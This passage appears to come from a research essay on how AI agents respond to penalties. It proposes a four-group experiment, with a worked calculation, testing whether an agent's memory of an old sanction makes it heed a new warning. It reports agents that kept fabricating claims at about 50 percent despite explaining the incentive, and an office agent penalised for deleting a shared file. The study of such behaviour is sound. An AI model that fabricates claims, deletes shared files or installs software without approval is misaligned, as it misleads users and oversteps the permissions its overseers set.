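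An agent's own explanation is not enough to settle the question. When every round included an explanation of the incentive, between 27 and 69 percent of the agents' stated reasons linked a loss of reputation or sales to their own claims and proposed removing those claims, but the agents still fabricated at a rate near 50 percent.

### An old sanction and a new threat

None of these experiments gives an agent a stored reflection on one penalty and then threatens it with a different one, though a study elsewhere may do so. Yang's longer-lasting note comes closest because it combines a lesson with a warning, but the researchers wrote it, and the lesson and the warning concern the same penalty for the same behaviour.

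Such an experiment could use the office agent's reflection on losing ten points for deleting a shared file. The new notice would announce that agents that install software without approval will lose access to the drive for a day. The experiment needs four groups, because the reflection might make an agent more cautious even without the notice, and the notice might work without the reflection. If $H$ is the percentage of agents that hold back, the extra effect of remembering the old sanction when facing the new threat is

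$$(H_{\text{both}} - H_{\text{threat}}) - (H_{\text{memory}} - H_{\text{neither}})$$

Suppose 20 percent of agents hold back when given neither text, 30 percent when given only the reflection, 60 percent when given only the notice, and 85 percent when given both. The reflection then adds more restraint when the notice is present than when it is absent, by $(85-60)-(30-20)=15$ percentage points. This would mean that the reflection made the agents take the new threat more seriously, in addition to making them more cautious in general.

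The reflection should describe the loss without advising the agent to ask for permission, since an agent could apply that advice directly to the software. A fifth group could receive the same notice but read about a task failure instead of a sanction. If this group held back as often as the group that read about the sanction, the old penalty would have no special effect. All the groups should also have some approved software to install, to show whether the agents have stopped installing anything at all.
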